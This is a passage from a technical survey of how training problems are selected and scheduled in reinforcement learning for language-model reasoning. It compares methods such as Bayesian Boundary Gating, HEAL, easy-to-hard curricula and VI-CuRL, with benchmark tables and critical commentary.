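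The estimate of 1/8 is often too high, though. A problem with p = 0.002 will occasionally show a success in eight rollouts, and its true pass@256 is only 40%. It is far more common for a solvable problem to show no success. A problem with a true pass@256 of 99% has an 87% chance of showing none in eight rollouts, so the "unsolved" group also contains many problems that the model can solve. More rollouts would better separate solvable problems from unsolvable ones. At p = 0.05, a problem shows no success 66% of the time with eight rollouts but only 19% of the time with 32.

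The calculation shows that these updates can't help, but not that they do harm. On a practised problem whose success rate is rising, pass@256 stays near 1. It declines on other problems, so the harm must come through the shared weights, by the narrowing described earlier.

### Training on one success band at a time

To test the argument, Chen and colleagues trained separate models on problems with exactly zero, one, four or eight correct rollouts out of eight. The policy still attempted every problem, but only problems with the chosen number of correct rollouts affected the weights. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the original model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the declines tended to grow with the success rate.

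This fits the calculation, but the bands also differ in the direction of their updates. Training on problems with no successes only makes sampled answers less likely, because all of them are wrong, while training on the band with eight successes only makes them more likely. As described above, Jin and colleagues found that entropy stays high when training only penalizes mistakes and collapses when it only reinforces successes. The bands would therefore probably rank the same way even if how close a problem was to being solved made no difference. A fairer test would change the band while holding the balance of positive and negative updates fixed.

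The band with four successes is closest to the high-signal selection discussed earlier, since reward variance peaks at a success rate of one half. It falls between the extremes, which is weak evidence that such selection may speed up narrowing compared with training on harder problems. The evidence is weak because the bands also contain different numbers of problems, so the models received different amounts of training.

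### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Chen and colleagues use their argument to derive Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k. A single estimate of the problem's success rate p would be too crude, so BBG starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After m successes in n rollouts, p follows a Beta(m + 1, n − m + 1) distribution, and the weight is the average of k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ over that distribution. With no successes, the weight is k(n + 1)/(n + k), or 8.73 for k = 256 and n = 8.

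| Correct rollouts in eight | Reward variance | Weight for k = 256 | Weight for k = 16 | Share of BBG's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.73 | 6.00 | 67.1% |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.27 | 2.09 | 23.3% |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.007 | 0.66 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.234 | 0.0002 | 0.19 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.250 | below 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0 |

BBG uses k = 16, a compromise between one attempt and 256, and drops any problem whose weight is below 0.09, which excludes everything solved at least half the time. This weighting is almost the reverse of selection by reward variance, because BBG gives the most weight to groups that GRPO and DAPO can't use at all and none to the groups with the highest variance.

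To learn from groups without successes, BBG needs an algorithm that gives their rollouts a negative advantage. It builds on W-RF, a version of REINFORCE that counts correct rollouts at 0.3 times their normal weight. The program can drop a problem only after the policy has attempted it, and it keeps sampling until it has 512 usable problems. BBG therefore saves computation in the weight updates but not in generating rollouts.

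### The cost in pass@1

The same argument suggests two simpler remedies, early stopping and masking. Early stopping here means taking the model from epoch 5 or 10 of the full run. Masking leaves out problems above a certain success rate. All the trained models below use W-RF.

| Training | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
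|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 96.2% | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 20 epochs | 76.5% | 94.4% | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Stopped at epoch 10 | 75.6% | 96.0% | 37.3% | 74.9% | 37.6% | 78.3% |
| Stopped at epoch 5 | 74.0% | 96.6% | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Masking 8 of 8 | 76.2% | 94.4% | 36.5% | 77.6% | 32.6% | 80.2% |
| Masking 6 of 8 and above | 73.6% | 96.0% | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
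| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

BBG is the only method that keeps pass@256 at or above the original model's on all three benchmarks. Its pass@1 is 0.9 to 1.8 points lower than the full W-RF run's, and its pass@256 is 2.2 to 4.8 points higher. GRPO's pass@1 is higher still, at 77.5% on MATH-500 and 39.6% on OlympiadBench, so a trainer who cares only about single answers would choose GRPO. On AIME 2025, BBG raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but the benchmark has 30 problems, so this is a gain of three problems.

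Stopping at epoch 5 lowers pass@1 by 2.2 to 2.9 points, more than the flat validation curve would suggest. That curve came from the ordinary run. W-RF learns less from each success, and its pass@1 was still rising after epoch 5. The best time to stop therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the data. The learning rate was also scheduled to decline over all 20 epochs and was still about 85% of its peak at the end of epoch 5, so a run planned for five epochs might do better than one cut off there.

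Chen and colleagues write that masking problems with six or more successes preserves nearly all of the pass@1 from full training. This holds on OlympiadBench, but pass@1 falls by 2.9 points on MATH-500 and 3.9 on MinervaMath. Masking only fully solved problems lowers the MinervaMath score even more (6.3 points), which is hard to explain except as noise. Each row is a single run, and the paper's two sets of scores for full W-RF training differ by up to a point, so small differences in the table mean little.

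BBG and stopping at epoch 10 have nearly equal pass@1, but BBG's pass@256 is 0.6 to 3.6 points higher, which is the best evidence for BBG over plain early stopping. However, no experiment compares BBG with a lower learning rate. In tests by Plyusov and colleagues, a lower learning rate recovered most of the pass@256 that their weighting method did, so it might also produce some of BBG's benefit.

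None of these results isolates the effect of selective sampling. The ordinary run drew all problems equally often, so it shows that overtraining happens without selection but can't show whether selection brings it on sooner. Masking and BBG change the selection, but both move training away from easy problems. Testing the effect of concentrating on the most informative problems would need two otherwise identical runs, one drawing problems by reward variance and the other uniformly, with pass@1 and pass@256 measured throughout.

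### Training on a single problem

The number of times a policy repeats a problem clearly doesn't determine when its test performance stalls. In the run by Chen and colleagues, held-out accuracy levelled off after the policy had attempted each problem 40 times. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which trained on a single problem, the policy attempted it more than a million times before its answers to that problem degenerated, and test scores rose for most of that time. The figures aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues used a smaller model (1.5 billion parameters).

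The problem that Wang and colleagues ranked first asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The model must find a constant and then take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. Before any training, 57.8% of the model's answers were already 12.7 or 12.70. The dataset's answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, but correcting it made little difference: the model scored 73.4% on MATH-500 with the corrected answer and 74.8% with the original.

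With this problem, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, after accuracy on the problem itself had levelled off. With another problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. These late gains depended heavily on an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the average improved little after about step 150, and adding it raised the average by 2.3 points. Once every rollout is correct, only the other terms of the objective, such as the bonus, still change the weights, so the late improvement can't be credited to the reward alone.

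Much of the total gain also comes from correcting the format of answers, which has little to do with mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH-500 to anything else, and only 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained on the six-benchmark average. They found that formatting explains a similarly large part of the gain from training on all 1,209 problems. This helps to explain how one problem could match the full set, since one problem is enough if both runs mostly teach the model to present its answers properly.

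Other models gained less from a single problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 17.8 points on average from one problem and 20.4 from the full set. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned long chains of reasoning from a stronger model, gained 6.9 points from one problem, 9.4 from four and 10.5 from 16, and the full set had a larger lead than it did with the other models. More data seems to help more when the model has less to learn about format, although the comparison covers only a few models.

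The experiment also tests selection by signal. Wang and colleagues first trained on the full set for 500 steps and ranked the problems by how much the success rate on each varied across epochs. This measure differs from the variance within a group of rollouts, and it saves no computing time because it requires a full training run. Training on the top-ranked problem alone brought the model to 74.0% on MATH-500, and training on the last of the 1,209 brought it to 72.2%. Problems that gave almost no reward did much worse. One with a wrong answer in the dataset reached 54.0%, and one that was too hard reached 45.0%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the 16 top-ranked problems gave an average of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for 16 random ones. As in the Sokoban experiments, avoiding problems without signal matters much more than ranking the rest.

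Training on a wrong answer does the most harm when the model can learn that answer. Changing the sail problem's answer to 4, which the model learned to give, lowered the MATH-500 score to 57.0%. Changing it to a number that the model never guessed gave a score of 64.4%, about the same as training with the entropy bonus alone.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several disciplines did better than natural ones. But Wang and colleagues' scores are for pass@1, which also held up in Chen and colleagues' run while pass@256 fell. A model trained on one problem could therefore narrow severely without its pass@1 score falling.

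### Small gaps between training and test scores

In some runs, training gains keep carrying over to new problems. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to produce output that follows a fixed grammar, such as lists of the people and places named in a text. Training and test performance stayed close throughout, so they saw no sign of severe overfitting.

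This is weak evidence about RLVR, because the reward comes from a frozen copy of the original model instead of a verifier. The frozen copy estimates how likely the output is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from the output. Training also adjusts only a small set of added weights and penalises distance from the original model, and both probably limit overfitting.

A small gap between training and test performance doesn't guarantee a good result either. When Tuccio and colleagues used only one half of the reward, the gap stayed small, but some models ended up worse than before training, through over-optimisation of an imperfect reward rather than overfitting. The smallest model's score on classifying scientific abstracts fell from 0.384 to 0.288 with one half and to 0.309 with the other.

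### Six hundred problems against seventeen thousand

Jin and colleagues varied the size and diversity of the training set. They took about 17,000 mathematics problems, grouped them into 1,000 clusters by how similarly Qwen2.5-Math-7B represented them, and trained on only the largest clusters. The nine largest contained 616 problems. For comparison, they drew random subsets of the same sizes, which should be more varied.

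| Training problems | Final entropy | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| About 17,000 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2,538, clustered | 0.087 | 43.3% | 75.1% |
| 2,538, random | 0.104 | 43.2% | 75.3% |
| 1,246, clustered | 0.086 | 44.0% | 72.0% |
| 1,246, random | 0.090 | 44.1% | 75.1% |
| 616, clustered | 0.024 | 45.1% | 69.6% |
| 616, random | 0.029 | 41.2% | 71.8% |

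Training on the 616 clustered problems gave slightly better accuracy than training on the full set, but pass@64 was almost five points lower and barely above the original model's. By accuracy alone, 96% of the data would seem unnecessary. The smallest set that matched the full set's pass@64 was the 1,246 random problems. A clustered set of that size had a lower pass@64, so the diversity of the problems seems to matter as well as their number.

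Entropy fell as the training set shrank, gradually at first and then sharply, to about a fifth of its full-data level with 616 clustered problems. At most sizes it was also lower for clustered problems than for random ones. This agrees with the pass@64 results at the two smallest sizes, but entropy doesn't predict accuracy. The models trained on the two sets of 616 problems ended with similar entropy but differed by 3.9 points in accuracy, mostly because the one trained on random problems scored 68.5% on MATH-500, compared with 78.6% for the one trained on clustered problems.

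The comparison can't show when a smaller set starts to overfit. Jin and colleagues tested each model at the checkpoint with the best score on AIME 2025, so a model that peaked early and then declined would look as good as one that stayed at its peak. AIME 2025 is also one of the five benchmarks in the average, which could favour checkpoints that scored well on it by luck. Without it, though, training on the 616 clustered problems still gives about the same average as training on the full set, at 52.0% against 51.5%.

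### Adding problems from outside the domain

If a small, uniform training set causes entropy to collapse, adding unrelated problems might slow the collapse. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with only 32 training problems from medicine, physics or programming. Entropy fell much further than with 1,000 problems from the same field. Mixing in random questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, slowed the fall, but entropy stayed much lower on the target problems than on the general questions.

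Their method, HEAL, makes two changes to this simple mixture. First, it selects 384 general questions by score instead of drawing them at random. Each question's score is the product of two numbers. One is highest when the model answers correctly half the time, so it again favors medium difficulty, this time in the added data. The other is the average entropy of the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in the model's answers.

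The second change adds a reward based on how entropy rises and falls from token to token in each rollout. A rollout on a target problem earns one extra point if its entropy pattern is closer to that of some rollout on a general question than to that of any other rollout in its own field. The aim is to raise entropy only as far as the general data do, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus has no such limit.

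The table gives average test scores in each field.

| Model | Field | 32 problems | 32 + 384 random general | HEAL | 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine | 41.7% | 42.0% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| | Physics | 32.3% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| | Programming | 34.6% | 35.9% | 41.3% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Medicine | 49.2% | 49.3% | 50.8% | 56.7% |
| | Physics | 42.6% | 44.1% | 47.0% | 44.6% |
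| | Programming | 47.4% | 49.5% | 53.4% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medicine | 44.1% | 44.4% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| | Physics | 20.8% | 20.2% | 22.4% | 21.8% |
| | Programming | 31.6% | 33.7% | 34.6% | 33.7% |

Random general questions raised the score in eight of nine cases, but only by one point on average. HEAL raised it in all nine, by 3.7 points on average, and in physics and programming it did better than training on 1,000 problems from the field. In medicine, two of the three models still scored 5.9 and 17.5 points lower than with the full set. Medical questions probably depend more on specific knowledge, which varied reasoning can't replace.

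Most of HEAL's advantage comes from its extra reward for answers with the right entropy pattern. On the smallest model, choosing the general questions carefully raised the average score by 1.3 points over the random mixture, the extra reward alone by 2.6, and both together by 3.8. HEAL adds this reward to the reward for correctness, so a wrong answer with the right entropy pattern gets as much reward as a correct answer without it. Accuracy still improved in these tests, but a longer run would give the policy more time to exploit the extra reward.

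General data can also help for reasons other than variety. When Liu and colleagues trained the smallest model on 10,000 commonsense questions and no mathematics, its score on MATH-500 rose from 55.6% to 62.8%, while training on 32 mathematics problems raised it only to 58.4%. Commonsense questions are unlikely to teach competition mathematics, so much of this gain probably comes from general habits such as finishing an answer and stating it clearly. The same habits may account for part of the improvement in the other fields. HEAL reports final test scores rather than the gap between training and test performance over time. It therefore shows that more varied data help when problems are scarce, but not whether they delay the point at which training gains stop carrying over to new problems.

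## Schedules fixed in advance

Unlike the selection rules described so far, a sampling schedule changes the selection criterion during training. In the simplest kind, a trainer ranks the problems and decides before training which part of the ranking to sample at each step. The program then follows this plan regardless of the model's performance.

### The choices in a schedule

The trainer first has to choose how to rank problems by difficulty. Some datasets come with difficulty labels, such as a school grade or the number of steps in a solution, but a model may not find the same problems hard as people do. A pass rate, the share of attempts that a model gets right, measures difficulty directly, though only for the model that made the attempts. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) defines difficulty as 1 − p, where p is the current policy's pass rate, so a problem gets easier as the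 policy learns, and a pass rate measured before training goes out of date. The trainer can also rank problems by the model's own confidence, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

The trainer then decides where sampling starts, where it ends and how fast it moves. If it moves too fast, the policy gets problems it can't solve yet. If it moves too slowly, the batches fill up with problems the policy always solves. Either way, all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from that group under GRPO.

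Finally, a schedule needs a minimum share for every group of problems, because many schedules let some groups fall to almost nothing. Drawing a tenth of each batch evenly from all groups prevents this, as it does for selection rules. With four groups, each then makes up at least 2.5% of the batch.

### Moving from easy to hard, or from some problems to all

Researchers use "curriculum" for two kinds of schedule that do different things. An easy-to-hard schedule moves a window along the difficulty ranking, from easy problems to hard ones. It is meant to prevent a stall at the start of training, when the policy would fail every attempt at the hardest problems and get no learning signal. It also later stops sampling the easy problems, so that the policy doesn't overfit to them.

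A widening schedule starts with a selected subset and adds the rest until it samples everything. It is meant to use selection early, when it helps most, and avoid the narrow coverage and altered goal that come from selecting for too long.

Easy-to-hard and widening schedules can look alike because a widening schedule often starts with easy problems. They differ at the end of training, when an easy-to-hard schedule draws almost only hard problems and a widening schedule draws all problems in their original proportions. Only the widening schedule is sure to finish by training on the original goal, so it is the more direct remedy for overfitting to informative data.

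A schedule can also widen by subject. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains on mathematics first and then on all subjects together. This recipe was developed on Qwen models. It brought negligible gains on a Llama model until training started from a version that already followed instructions and the mathematics stage went from medium problems to hard ones. The second change added an order by difficulty to the order by subject, but its contribution is unclear because both changes were made together.

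### Four schedules with formulas

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduces E2H ("easy to hard") Reasoner, a method that uses four difficulty levels: trivial, easy, medium and hard. In the number puzzle Countdown, the level depends on how many numbers the player must combine. For datasets without difficulty labels, the method has the original model attempt each problem 20 times, then divides the problems into quarters by error rate.

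In the formulas below, t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and K is the number of levels. The levels are numbered k = 0 to K − 1, so with four levels, trivial is 0 and hard is 3. Each formula gives a weight for level k, and dividing that weight by the sum of the weights for all levels gives the probability of drawing a problem from level k.

| Schedule | Weight of level k at step t |
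|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 during the level's own stage, 0 otherwise |
| Balanced | 1/K |
| Cosine | α(K − k − 1) + (1 − α)k, where α = ½(1 + cos(πt/T)) |
| Gaussian | exp(−(x − k)²/(2σ²)), where x = (t/T)^β × (K − 1) |

The sequential schedule is the traditional curriculum, with switching points that the trainer sets. The balanced schedule ignores difficulty, as GRPO normally does.

In the cosine schedule, α falls smoothly from 1 to 0. The weights of the four levels are 3, 2, 1 and 0 at the start, all 1.5 halfway through, and 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the end. The formula works only if the levels are numbered from 0. Numbering them 1 to 4 would make the starting weights 2, 1, 0 and −1, and a probability can't be negative.

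The Gaussian schedule places the trivial, easy, medium and hard levels at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and moves a point x along it. The closer a level is to x, the greater its weight and the more often the program samples it. The width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and β controls the pace at which x moves. With β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, a quarter of the way through training, x = √0.25 × 3 = 1.5, midway between easy and medium. Those two levels are 0.5 from x, so each has a weight of exp(−0.25/0.5) = 0.607. Trivial and hard are 1.5 from x, so each has a weight of exp(−2.25/0.5) = 0.011. The weights add up to 1.235, so the program samples the middle levels about 49% of the time each and the outer ones about 1% each.

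| Schedule | Point in training | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Start | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| | Halfway | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| | End | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Gaussian (β = 0.5, σ = 0.5) | Start | 88% | 12% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| | A quarter through | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| | Halfway | below 0.1% | 6% | 77% | 17% |
| | End | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 12% | 88% |

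A β below 1 makes x move quickly at first and slowly later. The trivial level would be sampled most for the first 17% of training with β = 1, but for less than the first 3% with β = 0.5. The Gaussian schedule approaches the sequential one as σ shrinks and the balanced one as σ grows.

The schedules also differ in the overall share of problems they draw from each level. Over a whole run, the cosine schedule draws 25% of its problems from each level, as balanced sampling does, so comparing the two isolates the effect of order. The Gaussian schedule in the table draws about 4% trivial, 22% easy, 43% medium and 30% hard problems. If it beats balanced sampling, the reason could be either the order or the mix. A fair control would draw problems at random in those same proportions.

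### Fading out easy tasks, and forgetting them

Parashar and colleagues want easy tasks early because the policy often solves them and gets frequent rewards. They then fade out the easy tasks because a model can learn simple patterns or short answers that succeed on them but skip the reasoning that hard tasks need. A two-number Countdown puzzle needs little more than arithmetic, whereas a six-number puzzle also requires judging the distance to the target and backtracking. Parashar and colleagues call the shortcut reward hacking, but the verifier is right to accept the short answers, so the shortcut is closer to the over-exploitation described earlier.

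Under GRPO, however, a trivial problem can reinforce a shortcut only while some attempts at it still fail. Once the policy always solves the problem, it does harm mainly by taking up space in the batch. Either effect could explain why the model trained with the cosine schedule solved none of the hard problems in the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld, while the model trained with balanced sampling solved over a fifth.

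If a schedule fades out easy tasks too sharply, the model may forget how to do them. A quarter of the way through training, one of the three Gaussian settings that Parashar and colleagues tried (σ = 0.25, β = 0.75) draws 99.9% of problems from the easy level and about one in 8,000 from the trivial level. By halfway, it has practically stopped drawing trivial problems. How much this matters depends on whether harder problems exercise the same skills. Six-number puzzles keep a model's arithmetic in practice, but other kinds of hard problems might not exercise the skills that easier ones need.

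To counter forgetting, *Forge* (2026) trains a model on easy, medium and hard optimisation problems in repeated cycles, with new problems in each cycle. The easy problems teach the model to give valid answers, and the harder ones push it towards the best answer. But reminding a model of earlier material can also lower accuracy, as happened when Zhan and colleagues brought back solved problems.

Parashar and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that a curriculum needs fewer samples than training directly on the hard task. Suppose the last stage needs M samples. Under their assumptions about how much simpler the earlier stages are, each one needs about half as many as the stage after it, so three stages need

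M × (1 + 0.51 + 0.26) = 1.77M

They then assume that direct training would need 1.8M samples, slightly more than the curriculum. But the number of samples direct training needs is the point in dispute. The error bound behind the argument also contains a term for the distance between the best solution to each easier task and the best solution to the final one. More samples can't reduce this term, and direct training doesn't have it. The proof concerns stages solved one after another, so it doesn't directly cover the cosine and Gaussian mixtures.

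### Widening from confident problems to all of them

*VI-CuRL* (Cai and Sugiyama, 2026) uses a widening schedule. It ranks problems by the model's confidence, so it can also run without a verifier, for example when the reward goes to answers that agree with the majority of their group.

1. The program draws 128 problems, and the policy writes eight rollouts for each.
2. The program computes a confidence score for each problem. This is 1 minus the average entropy of the tokens in its rollouts, with entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
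3. It keeps the most confident problems, up to a planned retention rate β. (This β is unrelated to the pace in the Gaussian schedule.) The rate rises in a straight line from 20% to 100% over the run.
4. It multiplies the contribution of each kept problem by 1/β and updates the policy.

At the start, the program keeps 20% of the 128 problems in each batch, rounded up to 26. The confidence threshold is the score of the 26th most confident problem, so it varies by batch. Halfway through, the program keeps 77 problems. It needs rollouts for all 128 problems to measure confidence, so dropping problems saves no generation time.

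The weight 1/β looks like the importance weighting described earlier, but it does something weaker. Every kept problem gets the same weight, which only makes up for the smaller number of problems and keeps the update at its usual scale. Nothing stands in for the discarded problems, so early training optimises a different average, and the size of this bias follows from a short calculation. If L is the average objective over all problems, then

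L − L(kept) = (1 − β) × (L(discarded) − L(kept))

If every problem's objective is at most M in absolute value, the difference is at most 2M(1 − β). At β = 0.2 this bound is 1.6M, not much tighter than the 2M that holds for any two averages. The bound reaches zero only when the program keeps every problem, which happens at the end of the published schedule.

Cai and Sugiyama point out that this result doesn't require confidence to be meaningful. It would also hold if problems were ranked by the length of the question. The result guarantees that the goal ends up right, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy ends up where training on all problems would have taken it.

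In return for the bias, the method is supposed to make updates less noisy. For a single sampled problem, the variance of the update is

(variation between rollouts + variation between problems)/β + (1 − β)/β × (size of the average update)²

Both variations are measured only among the kept problems. The last term comes from the chance that a problem is kept, and it affects how far the policy moves but not in which direction. On two 1.5-billion-parameter models, Cai and Sugiyama found that when β was about 0.2, both variations were 20% to 45% lower among the kept problems than among all problems. They conclude that the schedule reduces variance.

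The paper's own formula suggests the opposite. It divides the variations by β, here 0.2, so a reduction to between 0.55 and 0.80 of the full value makes that part of the variance 2.75 to 4 times as large. An average over 26 fairly consistent problems is still noisier than one over 128 less consistent ones. For the noise to fall, the variations would have to shrink to less than a fifth of their full value. The appendix of *VI-CuRL* states this condition and acknowledges that ranking by confidence doesn't guarantee it and that the measured ratios don't confirm it. Noise could still have fallen relative to the size of the average update if the updates from confident problems point in more similar directions, but the ratios don't measure that.

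The schedule seems to work, whatever the reason. The clearest test rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for low entropy, without checking its answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Problems used | Step 313 | Step 626 | Best during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.8% | 2.6% | 32.8% |
| All, weighted by confidence | 13.8% | 3.6% | 30.5% |
| Most confident 20% throughout | 30.2% | 7.8% | 30.2% |
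| Most confident 20%, widening to all | 31.7% | 32.5% | 36.7% |

The fixed filter delayed the collapse, and the widening schedule prevented it. This is direct evidence that a selection rule can help early and fail later if nothing relaxes it. However, a reward for low entropy is easy to exploit, so the collapse is over-optimisation of a bad reward. The result may not apply to overfitting under a correct verifier.

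Widening alone isn't enough. On a second model with the same reward, keeping random problems at the same rates gave 47.5%, compared with 47.4% for no schedule. Keeping the problems on which the model was least confident gave 46.5%, keeping those with the shortest answers gave 50.0%, and keeping those on which it was most confident gave 56.0%. When the model generates its own rewards, selecting for high confidence may help because its preferred answer is then more likely to be right.

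That can't be the whole explanation, because the schedule also helped when the verifier was correct. It raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4.9 points on four models, and pass@8 by 3.7 to 5.2 points. But the pass@8 figures look doubtful, because for one model trained without a schedule, allowing eight attempts instead of one raised the score from 50.3% to 80.7% on the AMC contest but only from 69.4% to 69.6% on MATH-500.

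### Strengthening the correction over time

A schedule can also keep the selection rule unchanged and gradually correct for its effects. This idea is older than RLVR. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues introduced prioritised experience replay for programs that learn to play Atari games. The method replays a stored move more often when the program's prediction of future reward was far off (a large temporal-difference error). According to *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026), it raised the median normalised score from 48% to 106% and improved results in 41 of 49 games.

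Drawing surprising moves more often also biases what the program learns. Schaul and colleagues therefore weight each update by

(u/q)ᶜ

where u/q is the importance weight defined earlier. At c = 0 there is no correction, and at c = 1 the correction is complete. They raise c in a straight line from a value such as 0.4 to 1 at the end of training, on the reasoning that bias matters most when learning is about to settle.

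The table applies this to the earlier example of sampling by reward variance, with a medium problem at p = 0.5 and a hard one at p = 0.01.

| c | Weight of the hard problem relative to the medium one | Total influence of the medium problem relative to the hard one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.7 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 25 | 1 |

Like a widening schedule, this one ends by optimizing the original objective, as long as every problem keeps some chance of being drawn. But hard problems occasionally produce large updates, which make the end of training noisier than it would be with uniform sampling.

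### What laboratories report

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025), a report on an early reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes starting with easier problems and moving to harder ones. It also describes sampling problems in proportion to 1 minus the success rate, so a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time comes up nine times as often as one it solves 90% of the time. The comparison experiment used a different schedule, which began with problems of all difficulties and switched to only hard ones at iteration 24, so the range of difficulties narrowed rather than widened.

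*Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, trained a 253-billion-parameter model mainly on scientific reasoning. A smaller model attempted every problem eight times, and the team discarded any problem with a pass rate of 0.75 or higher. The team then chose each batch to match a Gaussian distribution of pass rates, whose centre moved from high to low during training. When too few problems with the right pass rate remained, they filled the batch from the pass rates with the most problems left.

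After filtering, the easiest remaining problems were those the smaller model had solved five times out of eight. The "easy" start was therefore close to the medium difficulty at which reward variance peaks, at least for the smaller model. Bercovich and colleagues report that the schedule stabilised training and gave higher accuracy than training without one.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a later version for training on many kinds of task together, including mathematics, coding, following instructions and using tools. This time NVIDIA measured pass rates with the model to be trained, before reinforcement learning began, and removed only the tasks that the model always solved. The centre of the Gaussian fell linearly. Each batch had the same ratio of domains, which guaranteed a minimum share for every domain but not for every difficulty. When progress levelled off, NVIDIA measured the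 pass rates again with the best version of the model so far and built a new schedule.

With the same domain ratios, the schedule gave stable learning across domains, while random sampling favoured easier tasks and kept the model from learning harder ones effectively. According to the report, the Gaussian also prevented overfitting to very easy or very hard problems. The comparison supports the claim about stability better than the claim about overfitting, which would require comparing training and held-out scores.

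Mixing domains also seems to matter. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that training on a single type of task often damaged other abilities in ways that later training could not repair. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) likewise trains on all types together to help prevent regressions. It trains on software engineering in a separate stage only because those rollouts take much longer to generate.

NVIDIA's later reports keep parts of this approach. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adopts the Gaussian method for its data mixture and curriculum. For a specialised coding model, it also filters out problems that the model solves in all eight attempts. Training on the remaining 3,500 problems added 2.4 points on a coding benchmark. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) again measures rewards before training. It also schedules the limit on answer length, which rises from 80,000 to 128,000 tokens during the run.

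*Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) shows how measuring pass rates again can mislead. If a problem's recorded pass rate is zero, the next measurement can only be equal or higher, and on average it rises by the problem's true pass rate, p, even if the policy has learned nothing. For example, if 1,000 problems with p = 0.05 all happened to show no successes, a second measurement will put their average pass rate at about 5%, which looks like progress. Problems recorded as always solved can seem to get harder, because their measured pass rate can only stay the same or fall.

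*Follow the Mixed Groups* also notes that a Gaussian over pass rates doesn't by itself maximize the number of groups with mixed rewards. With 16 rollouts, 97% of groups are mixed at p = 0.8 but only 56% at p = 0.05, so starting with easy problems loses few mixed groups, while ending with hard ones could lose many. This later loss disappears if the policy improves enough in the meantime. A problem with a recorded pass rate of 5% may have a true success rate of 50% by the time the schedule reaches it, and then almost every group is mixed. The centre of the Gaussian therefore has to fall about as fast as the policy learns, and a trainer who fixes the schedule in advance has to guess that speed.

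## Schedules that follow the model's progress

Instead of guessing how fast the policy will learn, adaptive schedules measure its progress during training and choose the next problems accordingly.

### How quickly difficulty changes

Recorded success rates go out of date quickly. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* followed 1,495 GSM8K word problems through one GRPO run, sampling 32 answers per problem at each of 14 checkpoints. The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%. At the start, 270 problems had a success rate between 37.5% and 62.5%, where the signal is strongest. By the end, only 56 of them (21%) were still in that range, and 104 other problems had entered it.

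Some of this turnover is measurement error. With 32 answers, the estimate for a problem at p = 0.5 is typically off by nine percentage points. If the policy learned nothing between two measurements and success rates were spread evenly, about a third of the problems in the range would still appear to leave it. That accounts for most of the 41% that had left after 100 steps, but less than half of the 79% that had left by the end.

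The ranking of problems by difficulty changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the start and end of training. Problems mostly get easier together, so a trainer can keep the original ranking and only re-estimate which part of it suits the current policy.

### Moving a target difficulty

*Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdaRFT, which works this way. Each problem has a fixed difficulty score, the percentage of 128 attempts that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong. Training then repeats three steps.

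1. The program picks the 1,024 problems whose scores are closest to a target difficulty T, which starts at 0.
2. The policy answers them, the verifier scores the answers, and PPO updates the policy.
3. The program computes the average reward R and moves the target to T + 50 × tanh(2(R − 0.5)), keeping it between 0 and 100.

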